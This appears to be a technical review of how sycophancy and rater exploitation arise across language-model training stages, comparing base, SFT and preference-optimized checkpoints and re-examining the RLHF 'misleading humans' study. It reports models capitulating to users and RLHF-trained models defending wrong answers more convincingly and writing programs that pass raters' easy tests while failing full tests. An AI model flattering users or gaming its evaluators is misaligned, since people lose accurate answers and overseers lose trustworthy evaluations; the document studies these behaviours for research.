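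In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training, which introduced instruction data. Deference in conversation rose from 0.21 to 0.43 over the same interval. Capitulation to challenges that name no alternative rose from −0.03 to 0.17 over the next 2,000 steps. But deference to an opinion stated in the user's first message, when the model had no earlier answer to abandon, barely changed from about 0.33.

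Mid-training made the model follow the user more, but part of the jump in capitulation came from the model keeping better track of what the assistant had said. At the end of the first stage, the model reversed its planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark, which is close to chance. Adding the capitulation score of 0.24 gives a reversal rate of about 70% after an opposing opinion. By step 2,000, the reversal rates for the two opposing wordings were 95% and 87%, an average of 91%, which implies about 32% after a neutral remark. So of the 35-point rise in capitulation, roughly 21 points came from more reversals under pressure and 14 from fewer reversals without it.

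The timing of OLMo 3's rise in capitulation doesn't prove that instruction data caused it, because mid-training also added new mathematics, code and reasoning data. Apertus v1 8B, from the Swiss AI Initiative, also had instruction-style sources in its pretraining data, yet its capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining. It was 0.10 in the base model, 0.27 after SFT and 0.30 at release. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first measured checkpoint and showed no trend across its 53 checkpoints before SFT. Instruction data before SFT evidently isn't sufficient for a rise like OLMo 3's, though its amount, format and timing may matter. The researchers say they can locate changes in training but can't isolate the ingredient responsible. They also had to use plain speaker labels to see the OLMo 3 rise, because the early checkpoints failed a comprehension check when given the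 chat template.

Training after the base model usually makes less difference. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change in capitulation from base model to release was 0.11. OLMo 3 7B has two main post-training routes. The ordinary chat version (Instruct) lowered capitulation from the base model's 0.54 and the reasoning version (Think) raised it, each by roughly 0.15 or less. Training the chat version therefore appears to reduce capitulation if the base model is the reference, but to increase it if the reference is the checkpoint from before mid-training, because even a fall of 0.15 from 0.54 leaves capitulation well above that checkpoint's 0.24.

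The average doesn't show which questions a model yields on, so the researchers recorded how strongly pressure moved each checkpoint on each of the 240 accounts. They then tested whether adding this record to the checkpoint's answers without pressure improved predictions of the released model's record. Records from base models removed a median of 3% of the remaining prediction error, and at most 31%. Records from SFT checkpoints on the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 routes removed 39–89%, and those from DPO checkpoints generally removed more. A different chat model trained from the same base is a poor substitute. For Tülu 3 8B, the record from its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the error, while the record from the other model removed 19%.

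A base model can therefore yield about as often as its released descendant but on different questions, so similar averages before and after training don't show that training left the behavior unchanged. The exceptions were five versions of OLMo 3 7B trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. For these, the base model removed 33–94% of the error, so much more of the released model's pattern seems to come from pretraining when a pipeline skips SFT.

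### SFT on the answers of chat models

Researchers noticed early on that SFT alone could transfer a chat model's manner. In 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Their training data included about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, plus ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and public Discord servers. They used no reward model or preference optimization.

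About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model got 15% right, compared with 20% for its base model and 31% for ChatGPT. Training on questions similar to those in the test raised its score to 27%, so imitation could improve accuracy on a narrow task covered by the data.

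The imitation models had mainly learned style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time. The imitation model trained on the most data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's outputs authoritative in tone, and 98% of the imitation model's. The imitation models also became less toxic, partly by learning to decline requests as ChatGPT did.

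If a study used such a model as its SFT checkpoint, the reference would already have ChatGPT's confident manner and some of the approval that preference optimization can earn through style. The experiment shows that a model can win approval by imitating a preference-trained model while its factual accuracy falls. It doesn't fully establish exploitation of raters, because the accuracy scores and the human ratings come from different prompts, so the workers' false positive rate is unknown.

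Developers have since come to use this kind of data routinely. Forethought thinks that almost all current language models probably train on synthetic data, and describes how companies save successful answers from reinforcement learning and train later models on them. DeepSeek did this within a single pipeline, in R1's second SFT run.

Recent work also suggests that SFT data can be more sycophantic than preference data. Yang and colleagues identified directions in the activations of three open models that correspond to sycophancy, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated them. For all three models, the four most sycophantic datasets were SFT datasets. They infer that developers' choices about training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than human preferences are. These explanations overlap if chat models wrote the responses in those datasets, because human preferences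 may have shaped the models whose responses the developers chose.

### How inheritance biases the estimate

A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose a model would have a sycophancy rate of $h$ after SFT on human-written responses, and that the chat model writing its actual SFT data has a rate of $T$. If imitation closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap, the SFT checkpoint has a rate of $h + \lambda(T-h)$. If preference optimization then takes the model to a rate of $L$, the measured effect is

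$$L - h - \lambda(T - h).$$

With invented values of $h = 20\%$, $T = 50\%$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the SFT checkpoint's rate is 44%. If the new preference data also push the rate to 50%, preference training appears to add 6 points, but it would have added 30 after human-written SFT. If the new data favor less flattery and push the rate to 40%, preference training appears to remove 4 points, but it would have added 20 after human-written SFT.

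Both measurements correctly describe what the stage did to that checkpoint. But a small or negative number doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy, because preference training may have caused it in the model that generated the data. The same applies to a base model trained on a lot of chat-model text.

The endpoint of preference training can depend on its starting point, although the simple model assumes it doesn't. If the SFT checkpoint already flatters users and also serves as the reference policy, the KL penalty discourages training away from flattery, so the flattery could survive even when the new raters mildly dislike it.

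### Could the behavior come from human dialogue?

A more ordinary explanation for yielding in base models is that people defer to experts, soften disagreements and back down when challenged, and a model trained on their writing will learn to predict this. Perez and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for sycophancy at zero RLHF steps.

Yao and colleagues report evidence that fits this explanation. In all five of their lineages, the base model already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. They made ten such comparisons on four datasets, and the direction was the same in the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. Sensitivity to who is speaking could easily come from human text. Human dialogue is a less complete explanation for capitulation to a bare objection, because that behavior was largely absent from their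 base models and present from the first post-training checkpoint.

The best test is a model whose training data predates ChatGPT. Kissane and colleagues ran one for refusals, another behavior that people usually attribute to chat training. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% on average, while the matching chat models refused 90%. LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data was collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, still refused about half. In a further check, Pythia 12B, trained on an older public corpus called the Pile, refused 13%. It refused all of the requests when a prompt described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, although in many of those refusals it only said that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help.

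A base model can therefore learn to refuse without chat-model text in its training data, but the form of its refusals may depend on such text. LLaMA 1 tended to refuse in short, blunt statements, whereas its chat version gave long, moralizing explanations. The two newer base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, often refused much as chat models do. They stopped refusing when the researchers removed a single direction from their internal activations, which also controls refusal in their chat versions. Removing the corresponding direction from LLaMA 1 didn't stop it from refusing. The newer models seem to have inherited their refusals from chat-model text, but LLaMA 1 is also less capable and sometimes repeated the request instead of answering, so its age isn't the only possible reason for the difference.

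The same distinction would help with sycophancy. A base model's agreement with its user is weak evidence that it inherited the habit from a chat model, but opening with ChatGPT's usual compliments is stronger evidence. A more direct test would record which questions each model yields on, then check whether a new model's pattern is closer to that of the chat model that wrote its training data than to those of unrelated chat models.

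### Cleaner references and what they cost

Using an older model almost completely rules out ChatGPT's influence, but again makes it hard to separate the effects of contamination from those of ability. Results from LLaMA 1 or Pythia may also generalize poorly to current models, which are trained on different data and in more stages.

A documented corpus lets researchers look for instructions and chat-model text instead of guessing, but requiring one limits them to a small set of models, mostly from a few open projects. Even with documentation, researchers can identify deliberate additions, such as the Tülu 3 conversations, more easily than chatbot answers that people have pasted into web pages. They also can't tell how a dataset affected the model just from knowing that it is in the corpus.

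Human-written SFT data avoids the second route. Contractors wrote demonstrations for InstructGPT, but SFT datasets are now far larger, and paying people to write that much would be very expensive. A small human-written set could produce a less capable SFT checkpoint, and some of the later gain in approval would then come from learning to be helpful. Human writers can also flatter, and some may use chatbots to write their demonstrations.

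A checkpoint from before mid-training comes from the same lineage and requires no extra training if the developer has released it. However, these checkpoints are harder to test in conversation. OLMo 3 7B reversed its answer 46% of the time after a neutral remark, which shows how unstable the answers can be, so a neutral control like the one in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* is essential. The comparison also includes everything else that mid-training changed, and the web text used before mid-training may still contain chat-model output.

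A small training experiment could separate the effect of the instruction data from that of the rest of mid-training. To test a candidate dataset with little compute, the developers of OLMo 3 typically continued pretraining on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They were looking for gains in ability, but *Olmo 3* describes the procedure in enough detail for others to use it to study sycophancy. One run could use conversations written by chat models and another could use human-written conversations on the same topics, with the web-only run as the reference. This requires access to the training data and enough computing power for several runs, and the result might not hold for a full mid-training mix.

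## What does a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint hold constant?

Using the SFT checkpoint from which preference optimization started as the reference model avoids many of the problems with base models. The checkpoint answers in the same chat format as the preference-optimized model, which began with any habits the checkpoint had inherited from other chat models. Preference optimization also uses this checkpoint in its calculations, which is another reason to treat it as the control.

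### Where the checkpoint enters PPO and DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard pipeline, which uses the SFT checkpoint in four places. The checkpoint generates the pairs of responses that people compare. It often provides the starting weights of the reward model, which has an extra layer on top. It also provides the starting weights of the model that PPO trains, and a frozen copy of it is the reference policy.

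If $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is this checkpoint, PPO maximizes the average, over prompts and the model's own responses, of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is the reward minus the KL penalty, written for a single response. When training begins, the two log-probabilities are equal, so the penalty is zero. It grows as the model becomes more likely to produce responses that the SFT checkpoint would rarely produce. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so Ouyang and colleagues could apply the penalty token by token. They wanted to stop PPO from over-optimizing the reward model, which is accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on. The penalty also keeps the model from producing the same few high-scoring answers every time.

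The DPO loss contains an implicit reward,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

and training minimizes $-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$. If training starts from the SFT checkpoint, every implicit reward is zero at first and the loss is $\log 2$ for every pair, even where the SFT checkpoint already strongly favored one of the responses. Each step then raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, which starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns the pair.

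In theory, PPO and DPO have the same best solution, in which $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. For any two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, this gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}.$$

At the exact solution to the training objective, the trained model's log-odds are the SFT checkpoint's log-odds plus a term that depends only on the reward. Subtracting the SFT checkpoint's log-odds therefore leaves only the reward's contribution, which isn't true of other reference models. Real training runs stop short of this solution, so the subtraction is only approximate.

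The formula also shows why the same preference data can have different effects on different SFT checkpoints. Suppose that flattering responses always get $2\beta$ more reward than other responses. If an SFT checkpoint's rate of flattering responses is 50%, it would rise to 88%, an increase of 38 percentage points. If the rate is 2%, it would rise to only 13%, an increase of 11 points. The change in log-odds is 2 in both cases, so a study that reports log-odds as well as percentages is easier to compare with others.

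### What the two models share, and what still differs

The SFT checkpoint and the preference-optimized model have the same architecture, pretraining, mid-training and SFT data. Preference optimization starts from the checkpoint's weights. Both models also use the same chat template and have learned the same instruction format, so a researcher can give them identical input without writing a special prompt for either.

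Several things still differ:

- The later model has had more gradient steps. In one set of runs, Bhatia and colleagues trained with DPO on 60,908 pairs for three epochs in batches of 32, which comes to about 5,700 extra updates.
- It has seen new prompts. HH-RLHF, one of their preference datasets, includes safety-sensitive requests, and practice on these could change how often a model refuses.
- It has seen new response text. Developers often reuse public preference datasets, whose responses come from other models, and DPO can pass on some of those models' wording.
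- PPO trains the model on responses that it generates itself, and these change as training goes on. SFT uses a fixed set of responses.
- The later model may write longer answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in two popular preference datasets differ in surface features such as verbosity, tone and writing style. If raters or automatic judges like longer answers, approval can rise for this reason alone.

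The preference stage can include other training, such as the pretraining updates in InstructGPT's PPO runs. Comparing a model with its SFT checkpoint therefore measures the effect of everything in the preference stage, not just the preference judgments. Isolating the effect of the judgments requires extra training runs, such as one that continues SFT on the chosen responses alone.

The right checkpoint also depends on the stage under study. In Tülu 3, RLVR follows DPO, so the control for the RLVR stage is the DPO checkpoint, not the SFT checkpoint.

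### How much each stage changes a model's stances

Bhatia and colleagues' *Value Drifts* measured SFT and preference optimization separately in the same model lineages. They fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) for three epochs on either WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and they used the English part, which has about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca has about 47,000 examples, mostly of ordinary tasks, generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO to the SFT checkpoints, using either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF as preference data.

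To measure a model's values, they wrote a test of 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, climate change and the death penalty. The questions came from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. Each model answered every question five times, in at most 256 tokens. GPT-4o then gave the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. If $v_t(T)_s$ is the average probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at checkpoint $t$, the drift between two checkpoints is

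$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s.$$

The researchers also recorded what fraction of a stage's training steps passed before the stance came close to its highest or lowest level. Two of them checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with 92%. On a sample of 25,000 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o about 93% of the time.

SFT changed stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the model was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.01 and of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes fit the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals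 of some kind by the chatbot.

The researchers conclude that SFT largely sets a model's values and that ordinary preference optimization changes them minimally or not at all. Their own figures for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut:

| Change in probability | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion, neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration, support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
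| Immigration, neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change, support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate change, neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The largest of these changes is smaller than the 0.38 change from SFT on WildChat, but several are too large to call minimal. SimPO increased support for immigration slightly more than SFT on Alpaca did. All three algorithms also made the model less neutral on all three topics. If the starting model had learned from WildChat to refuse, preference optimization may simply have made it more willing to answer.

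SFT's share of the change is also harder to measure than preference optimization's. The "before" model for SFT was a base model, which the researchers prompted only by adding "Response:" to the question. Some of the apparent drift during SFT may therefore come from the model learning to answer questions at all, which isn't a problem when comparing models before and after preference optimization.

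### The same preference data on different SFT checkpoints

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the changes were small because of the preference data rather than the algorithms, since the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF usually took similar stances. To test this, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. The supportive response was always the chosen one in one condition and always the rejected one in the other.

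With this data, preference optimization could change stances a great deal. DPO raised the WildChat-trained Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 in the first condition and its opposition by 0.46 in the second. PPO barely changed the model's support in either condition. The researchers attributed this to the KL penalty.

Their appendix also gives results for models fine-tuned on Alpaca, and these are quite different. Averaged over the 11 topics, the changes for Llama 3 3B are as follows:

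| Algorithm | SFT data | Rise in support when supportive responses are chosen | Rise in opposition when opposing responses are chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | WildChat | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| PPO | Alpaca | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| DPO | WildChat | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| DPO | Alpaca | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| SimPO | WildChat | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| SimPO | Alpaca | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When opposing responses were chosen, DPO changed the WildChat model about nine times as much as PPO did, but PPO changed the Alpaca model more than DPO did. Two researchers who each used only one of these SFT checkpoints could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which algorithm influences values more. The finding that PPO preserves what SFT taught seems to hold only for the WildChat models.

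The appendix prints the same Alpaca figures for Qwen3-4B, almost certainly by mistake, so they may belong to that model instead. The contrast would remain even then, because in the WildChat-trained Qwen model PPO increased opposition by only about 0.01 on average, while DPO increased it by 0.23.

The KL penalty can't fully explain PPO's small effect on the WildChat models if the same penalty allowed a change of 0.36 elsewhere. PPO may also have had little effect because it learns only from the model's own responses. When most of those responses avoid taking sides, the reward model has few opinions to reward. Alpaca's smaller rise in support is easier to explain, since the Alpaca models were already supportive and their support could not increase as much.

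Comparisons between the algorithms are also hard to interpret because DPO ran at 20 times the learning rate of PPO and SimPO. Each algorithm used settings that earlier work recommended, which is reasonable for comparing the algorithms as they are typically used. But part of DPO's larger effect on the WildChat models may come from its learning rate rather than its loss function.

### How long SFT lasts

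Two SFT checkpoints can also differ only in how long they trained. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, which they trained to find security flaws in C and C++ code. Each test item paired flawed code with its repaired version, and the model had to find the flaw in the first and recognize that it was gone from the second. For SFT, the researchers used reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and kept only the examples that another model judged correct.

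One study ran DPO from SFT checkpoints saved after different numbers of epochs. Researchers often begin preference optimization after only one or two epochs of SFT, but longer SFT helped in this case. The DPO model that started from the five-epoch checkpoint scored 34.9% higher, in relative terms, than the one that started from the one-epoch checkpoint. For ORPO, which combines SFT and preference optimization in one loss and has no reference policy, the difference was 14.5%. ORPO did better than DPO after one epoch of SFT, but DPO had overtaken it by the fifth.

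These percentages compare the DPO models' final scores, not each model's gain over its SFT checkpoint. Some of the improvement came from starting at a higher level. The preference data probably changed too, because the researchers built DPO pairs by sampling eight responses to each question from the SFT model, and a better SFT model produces different correct and incorrect answers. Changing the checkpoint can therefore change the starting weights, the reference policy and the preference data together.

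In the final comparison, the original Qwen3-4B, already a chat model, solved 7.5% of the test items, the SFT model 15.0% and the DPO model 16.9%. SFT and DPO together added 9.5 points to the original model's score, of which DPO added only 2.0. The 16.9% appears to be for the DPO model that started from the five-epoch SFT checkpoint. If so, the one that started from the one-epoch checkpoint scored about 12.6%. Comparing that model with the five-epoch SFT checkpoint would suggest that DPO had reduced accuracy by 2.4 points, even if it had improved on the one-epoch checkpoint.

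More SFT didn't help every method. Li and colleagues also used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO's relative gains over its SFT checkpoint shrank as SFT went on, and starting from the five-epoch checkpoint gave a final score 9.1% lower than starting from the three-epoch one. The researchers think too much SFT made the responses less varied, so the model was less likely to find better answers. They ran GRPO without a KL penalty, so the choice of SFT checkpoint can matter even when the training objective has no reference policy.

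In this study, a language model judged whether responses were correct, with no human raters involved. The study shows that the amount of SFT can change what later training achieves, but it doesn't show whether longer SFT would increase or reduce exploitation of raters.

### Parent checkpoints and separately trained models

The SFT checkpoint from which preference optimization actually started is the trained model's immediate parent. A study may use another SFT model instead, perhaps because the developer didn't release the parent. The other model could have the same base model and even the same SFT data, but the difference in scores then has two parts:

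$$Y(\text{trained}) - Y(\text{other}) = \big[Y(\text{trained}) - Y(\text{parent})\big] + \big[Y(\text{parent}) - Y(\text{other})\big].$$

Only the first part is an effect of preference optimization. The second comes from differences between two SFT runs, such as their data, their length or the random order of their examples. Testing on more questions won't remove it. The InstructGPT study has this problem, because PPO didn't start from the SFT model that the study's raters saw.

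Researchers can also use the parent for a paired comparison, which looks at how the answer to each question changed. If the parent corrects a user's mistake and the trained model agrees with the mistake, something in the preference stage probably changed that answer. The same observation is ambiguous with another SFT model as the reference, because that model and the parent may have disagreed on the question before preference optimization began.

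Pairing also makes the estimate more precise if the parent and the trained model give the same answer to most questions. Suppose a study asks 500 questions and the trained model is sycophantic on 25 more of them than the reference model, a difference of 5 percentage points. In the invented figures below, the trained model differs from the parent on 65 questions and from the separately trained model on 215.

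| Reference model | Only the trained model is sycophantic | Only the reference model is sycophantic | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 45 | 20 | 5 points | 2 to 8 points |
| Separately trained SFT model | 120 | 95 | 5 points | −1 to 11 points |

The estimate is the same, but only the comparison with the parent clearly shows an increase. Such differences are realistic, judging by another chat model built on the same base, which poorly predicted which questions Tülu 3 would yield on. Random sampling can also change an answer without any training. Researchers should therefore collect several responses per question, as Bhatia and colleagues did, so that they don't mistake this variation for an effect of the preference stage.

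When the parent isn't available, researchers can train both stages themselves. Rafailov and colleagues had a similar problem when they used public preference data without access to the SFT model that wrote the responses. They fine-tuned a new model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference policy. If a DPO run also starts from this substitute, its parent is known, and a before-and-after comparison is valid for that run. The comparison doesn't show what preference optimization did to the developer's model, which started from different weights.

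## How can a faulty supervised checkpoint distort the result?

Comparing a preference-optimized model with its own SFT checkpoint controls for pretraining, chat format and SFT data, but the checkpoint may still be bad at the task. If it guesses its answers or gives incoherent arguments for them, the measured effect of preference optimization can depend heavily on those faults. The best-known human study of rater exploitation has this problem.

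### A blinded study with an SFT reference

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with answer keys. One used questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced each question's four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The other used programming problems from APPS, which had an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

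For the reading task, the researchers made the SFT checkpoint by fine-tuning the base model Llama-2-7B on 531 examples of human answers and arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B on reference solutions to 2,148 problems. They then trained both checkpoints with PPO.

The reading task had two versions with different reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers and their supporting arguments. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users say which of two chatbots replied better. Programming had too little human data to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that raters mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The easiest tests were the ones that the most programs from the SFT checkpoint passed, so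 the checkpoint also helped define the reward.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. Raters didn't know which model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice. They reported, in steps of 25%, how confident they were that the output was correct, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance.

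| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluation error, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward, Wen and colleagues report that it fell by 1.8 points, which is enough information to work out where the extra approval came from. Approval and evaluation error both include the wrong answers that raters accept. With correctness $c$ and false positive rate $f$, the formulas for the two outcomes add up to

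$$\text{approval} + \text{evaluation error} = c + 2(1-c)f.$$

The share of all answers that were wrong but accepted, $(1-c)f$, therefore rose by $(9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3$ points. The share that were right and accepted rose by only 0.1 points, so almost all of the gain in approval came from mistakes that raters missed.

Depending on the task and reward, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors on the trained model than on the SFT checkpoint, so a few gullible raters don't explain the results. Raters also didn't try less hard on the trained model, since they used the full three minutes for both models' reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

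### Why one checkpoint has two "before" rates

Both reading experiments started from the same SFT checkpoint, yet its false positive rate is 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. The rates can differ because Wen and colleagues calculated them only on questions that both the checkpoint and the trained model got wrong, so changing the trained model changes which of the checkpoint's mistakes count.

In an invented example, the SFT checkpoint gets 100 questions wrong. Raters accept 30% of its answers on the 60 questions where the mistake is obvious and 60% on the other 40, so its overall false positive rate is 42%. If a trained model shares 20 of the obvious mistakes and all 40 of the less obvious ones, the checkpoint's false positive rate on the questions they both get wrong is 50%. If another trained model shares 50 of the obvious mistakes and 10 of the less obvious ones, that rate is 35%, although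 neither the checkpoint nor the raters have changed.

The rule usefully keeps the questions the same, so the false positive rate can't rise just because a more accurate model's remaining mistakes are on harder questions. Because the reading task has only two options, the rule also meant that both models defended the same wrong answer, so raters were effectively comparing two arguments for it.

The drawback is that the rate describes a pair of models rather than either model alone, so rates from different pairs can't be compared directly. Changes from SFT to DPO and from DPO to RLVR also need not add up to the change from SFT to RLVR. For a whole checkpoint series, researchers could use only the questions that every checkpoint gets wrong, but each added checkpoint leaves fewer of them. Reporting the rate over all of each model's wrong answers would also help. For the general reward, this second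 rate seems to have risen by about 17 points, compared with 23.5 points on the shared mistakes. That estimate divides the 9.3-point increase in accepted mistakes by the share of answers that were wrong, which was roughly half.

The sampling of questions is another possible cause of the 5.7-point gap between the two "before" rates. For each pair of models, Wen and colleagues drew 200 questions that both models got right or both got wrong, in balanced numbers, and 50 on which they differed, then reweighted the results to represent the full set. Each false positive rate therefore rests on about 100 questions, and with one rating per question its margin of error would be about 10 points either way. The checkpoint's overall evaluation error also differs between the experiments (42.9% and 40.8%), even though the shared-mistake rule doesn't apply to that figure. Different questions or raters could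 easily explain the gap between the "before" rates, but they are unlikely to explain the rises of 18 to 24 points after training.

### Persuasion or basic competence?

Raters' comments show that many of the SFT checkpoint's arguments for wrong answers were bad. The checkpoint sometimes defended one option at the start and the other at the end, or invented evidence unrelated to its answer. The RLHF models also invented evidence, but they used it consistently and raters found it more convincing.

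A rater can reject a self-contradictory argument without looking at the passage. Suppose that 40% of a checkpoint's wrong arguments are incoherent, and that raters accept 10% of those and 65% of the coherent ones. The false positive rate is then 43%. If training makes every argument coherent and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 65%, even though coherent arguments are no more persuasive than before. These figures are invented, but they are close to the real ones for the task-specific reward.

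People are still worse off if a model defends its mistakes coherently. But more SFT could also have made the model's defenses coherent, and this checkpoint was trained on only 531 examples, compared with about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT's SFT model. The 24-point rise may therefore be due as much to the weakness of this checkpoint as to training on human approval.

The programming results are harder to explain in this way. The checkpoint's faulty programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, whereas the trained model's could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, only the trained model's program fooled the rater, though it passed 26.8% of the full APPS tests and the checkpoint's passed 58.3%. In other examples, the trained model's program also did better on the full tests. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complex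 control flow, so raters relied more on tests and less on reading the code. A model that earns reward for passing two easy tests could plausibly learn to write such programs.

Wen and colleagues also ran PPO with true correctness as the reward, then had raters judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiments. How much more convincing mistakes become therefore depends on the reward, not only on further reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint. In the programming task, raters also became more confident and better calibrated.

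For the reading task, this control leaves the question of coherence open. The correctness reward depended only on the chosen option, so nothing rewarded the model for improving its arguments. The arguments generally stayed unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure", which counted as not accepting the answer. A fairer control for coherence would reward arguments for being consistent and relevant, but not for their effect on raters.

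### A re-examination of the reading task

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on the study. Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward and the original code, and saw the same pattern: the reward rose while accuracy fell. But their trained models had learned to give the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of answers. When they tested the SFT checkpoint that Wen and colleagues had released, it answered B in 88.5% of cases, which Wen and colleagues hadn't known.

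If the right answers are evenly split between A and B, a model that answers B 88.5% of the time can score at most 61.5%, even if all its A answers are right. The original checkpoint scored about 52%, roughly what it would get by picking letters without reading the question.

The cause seems to be that the model usually received too little of the story. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's response, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the story.

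An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

The checkpoint's preference for B can also affect the false positive rate, because of the rule about shared mistakes. Suppose the checkpoint's choice of letter is unrelated to the right answer. A trained model that always answers B would then share a mistake with it on about 44% of all questions, while one that always answers A would do so on only about 6%, all of them questions where the checkpoint chose A, its less common answer. If the two trained models in the study favored different letters, raters could have judged two very different samples of the same checkpoint's mistakes.

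For a corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. This required a longer context window, so they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. They also changed the reward model's prompt and had the language model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% before PPO to 72% afterwards, while the original study's had gone from about 52% to 50%. (Their appendix describes the training curve as rising from 36% to 70%, so even here the size of the gain depends on which "before" figure one uses.)

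They then put the shortened stories back and withheld the story from the reward model again, keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. This undercuts their claim that the missing text alone caused it, since the new model or the new prompts were enough to remove it. However, accuracy originally fell by only 1.8 points, so the absence of a fall in another run isn't strong evidence.

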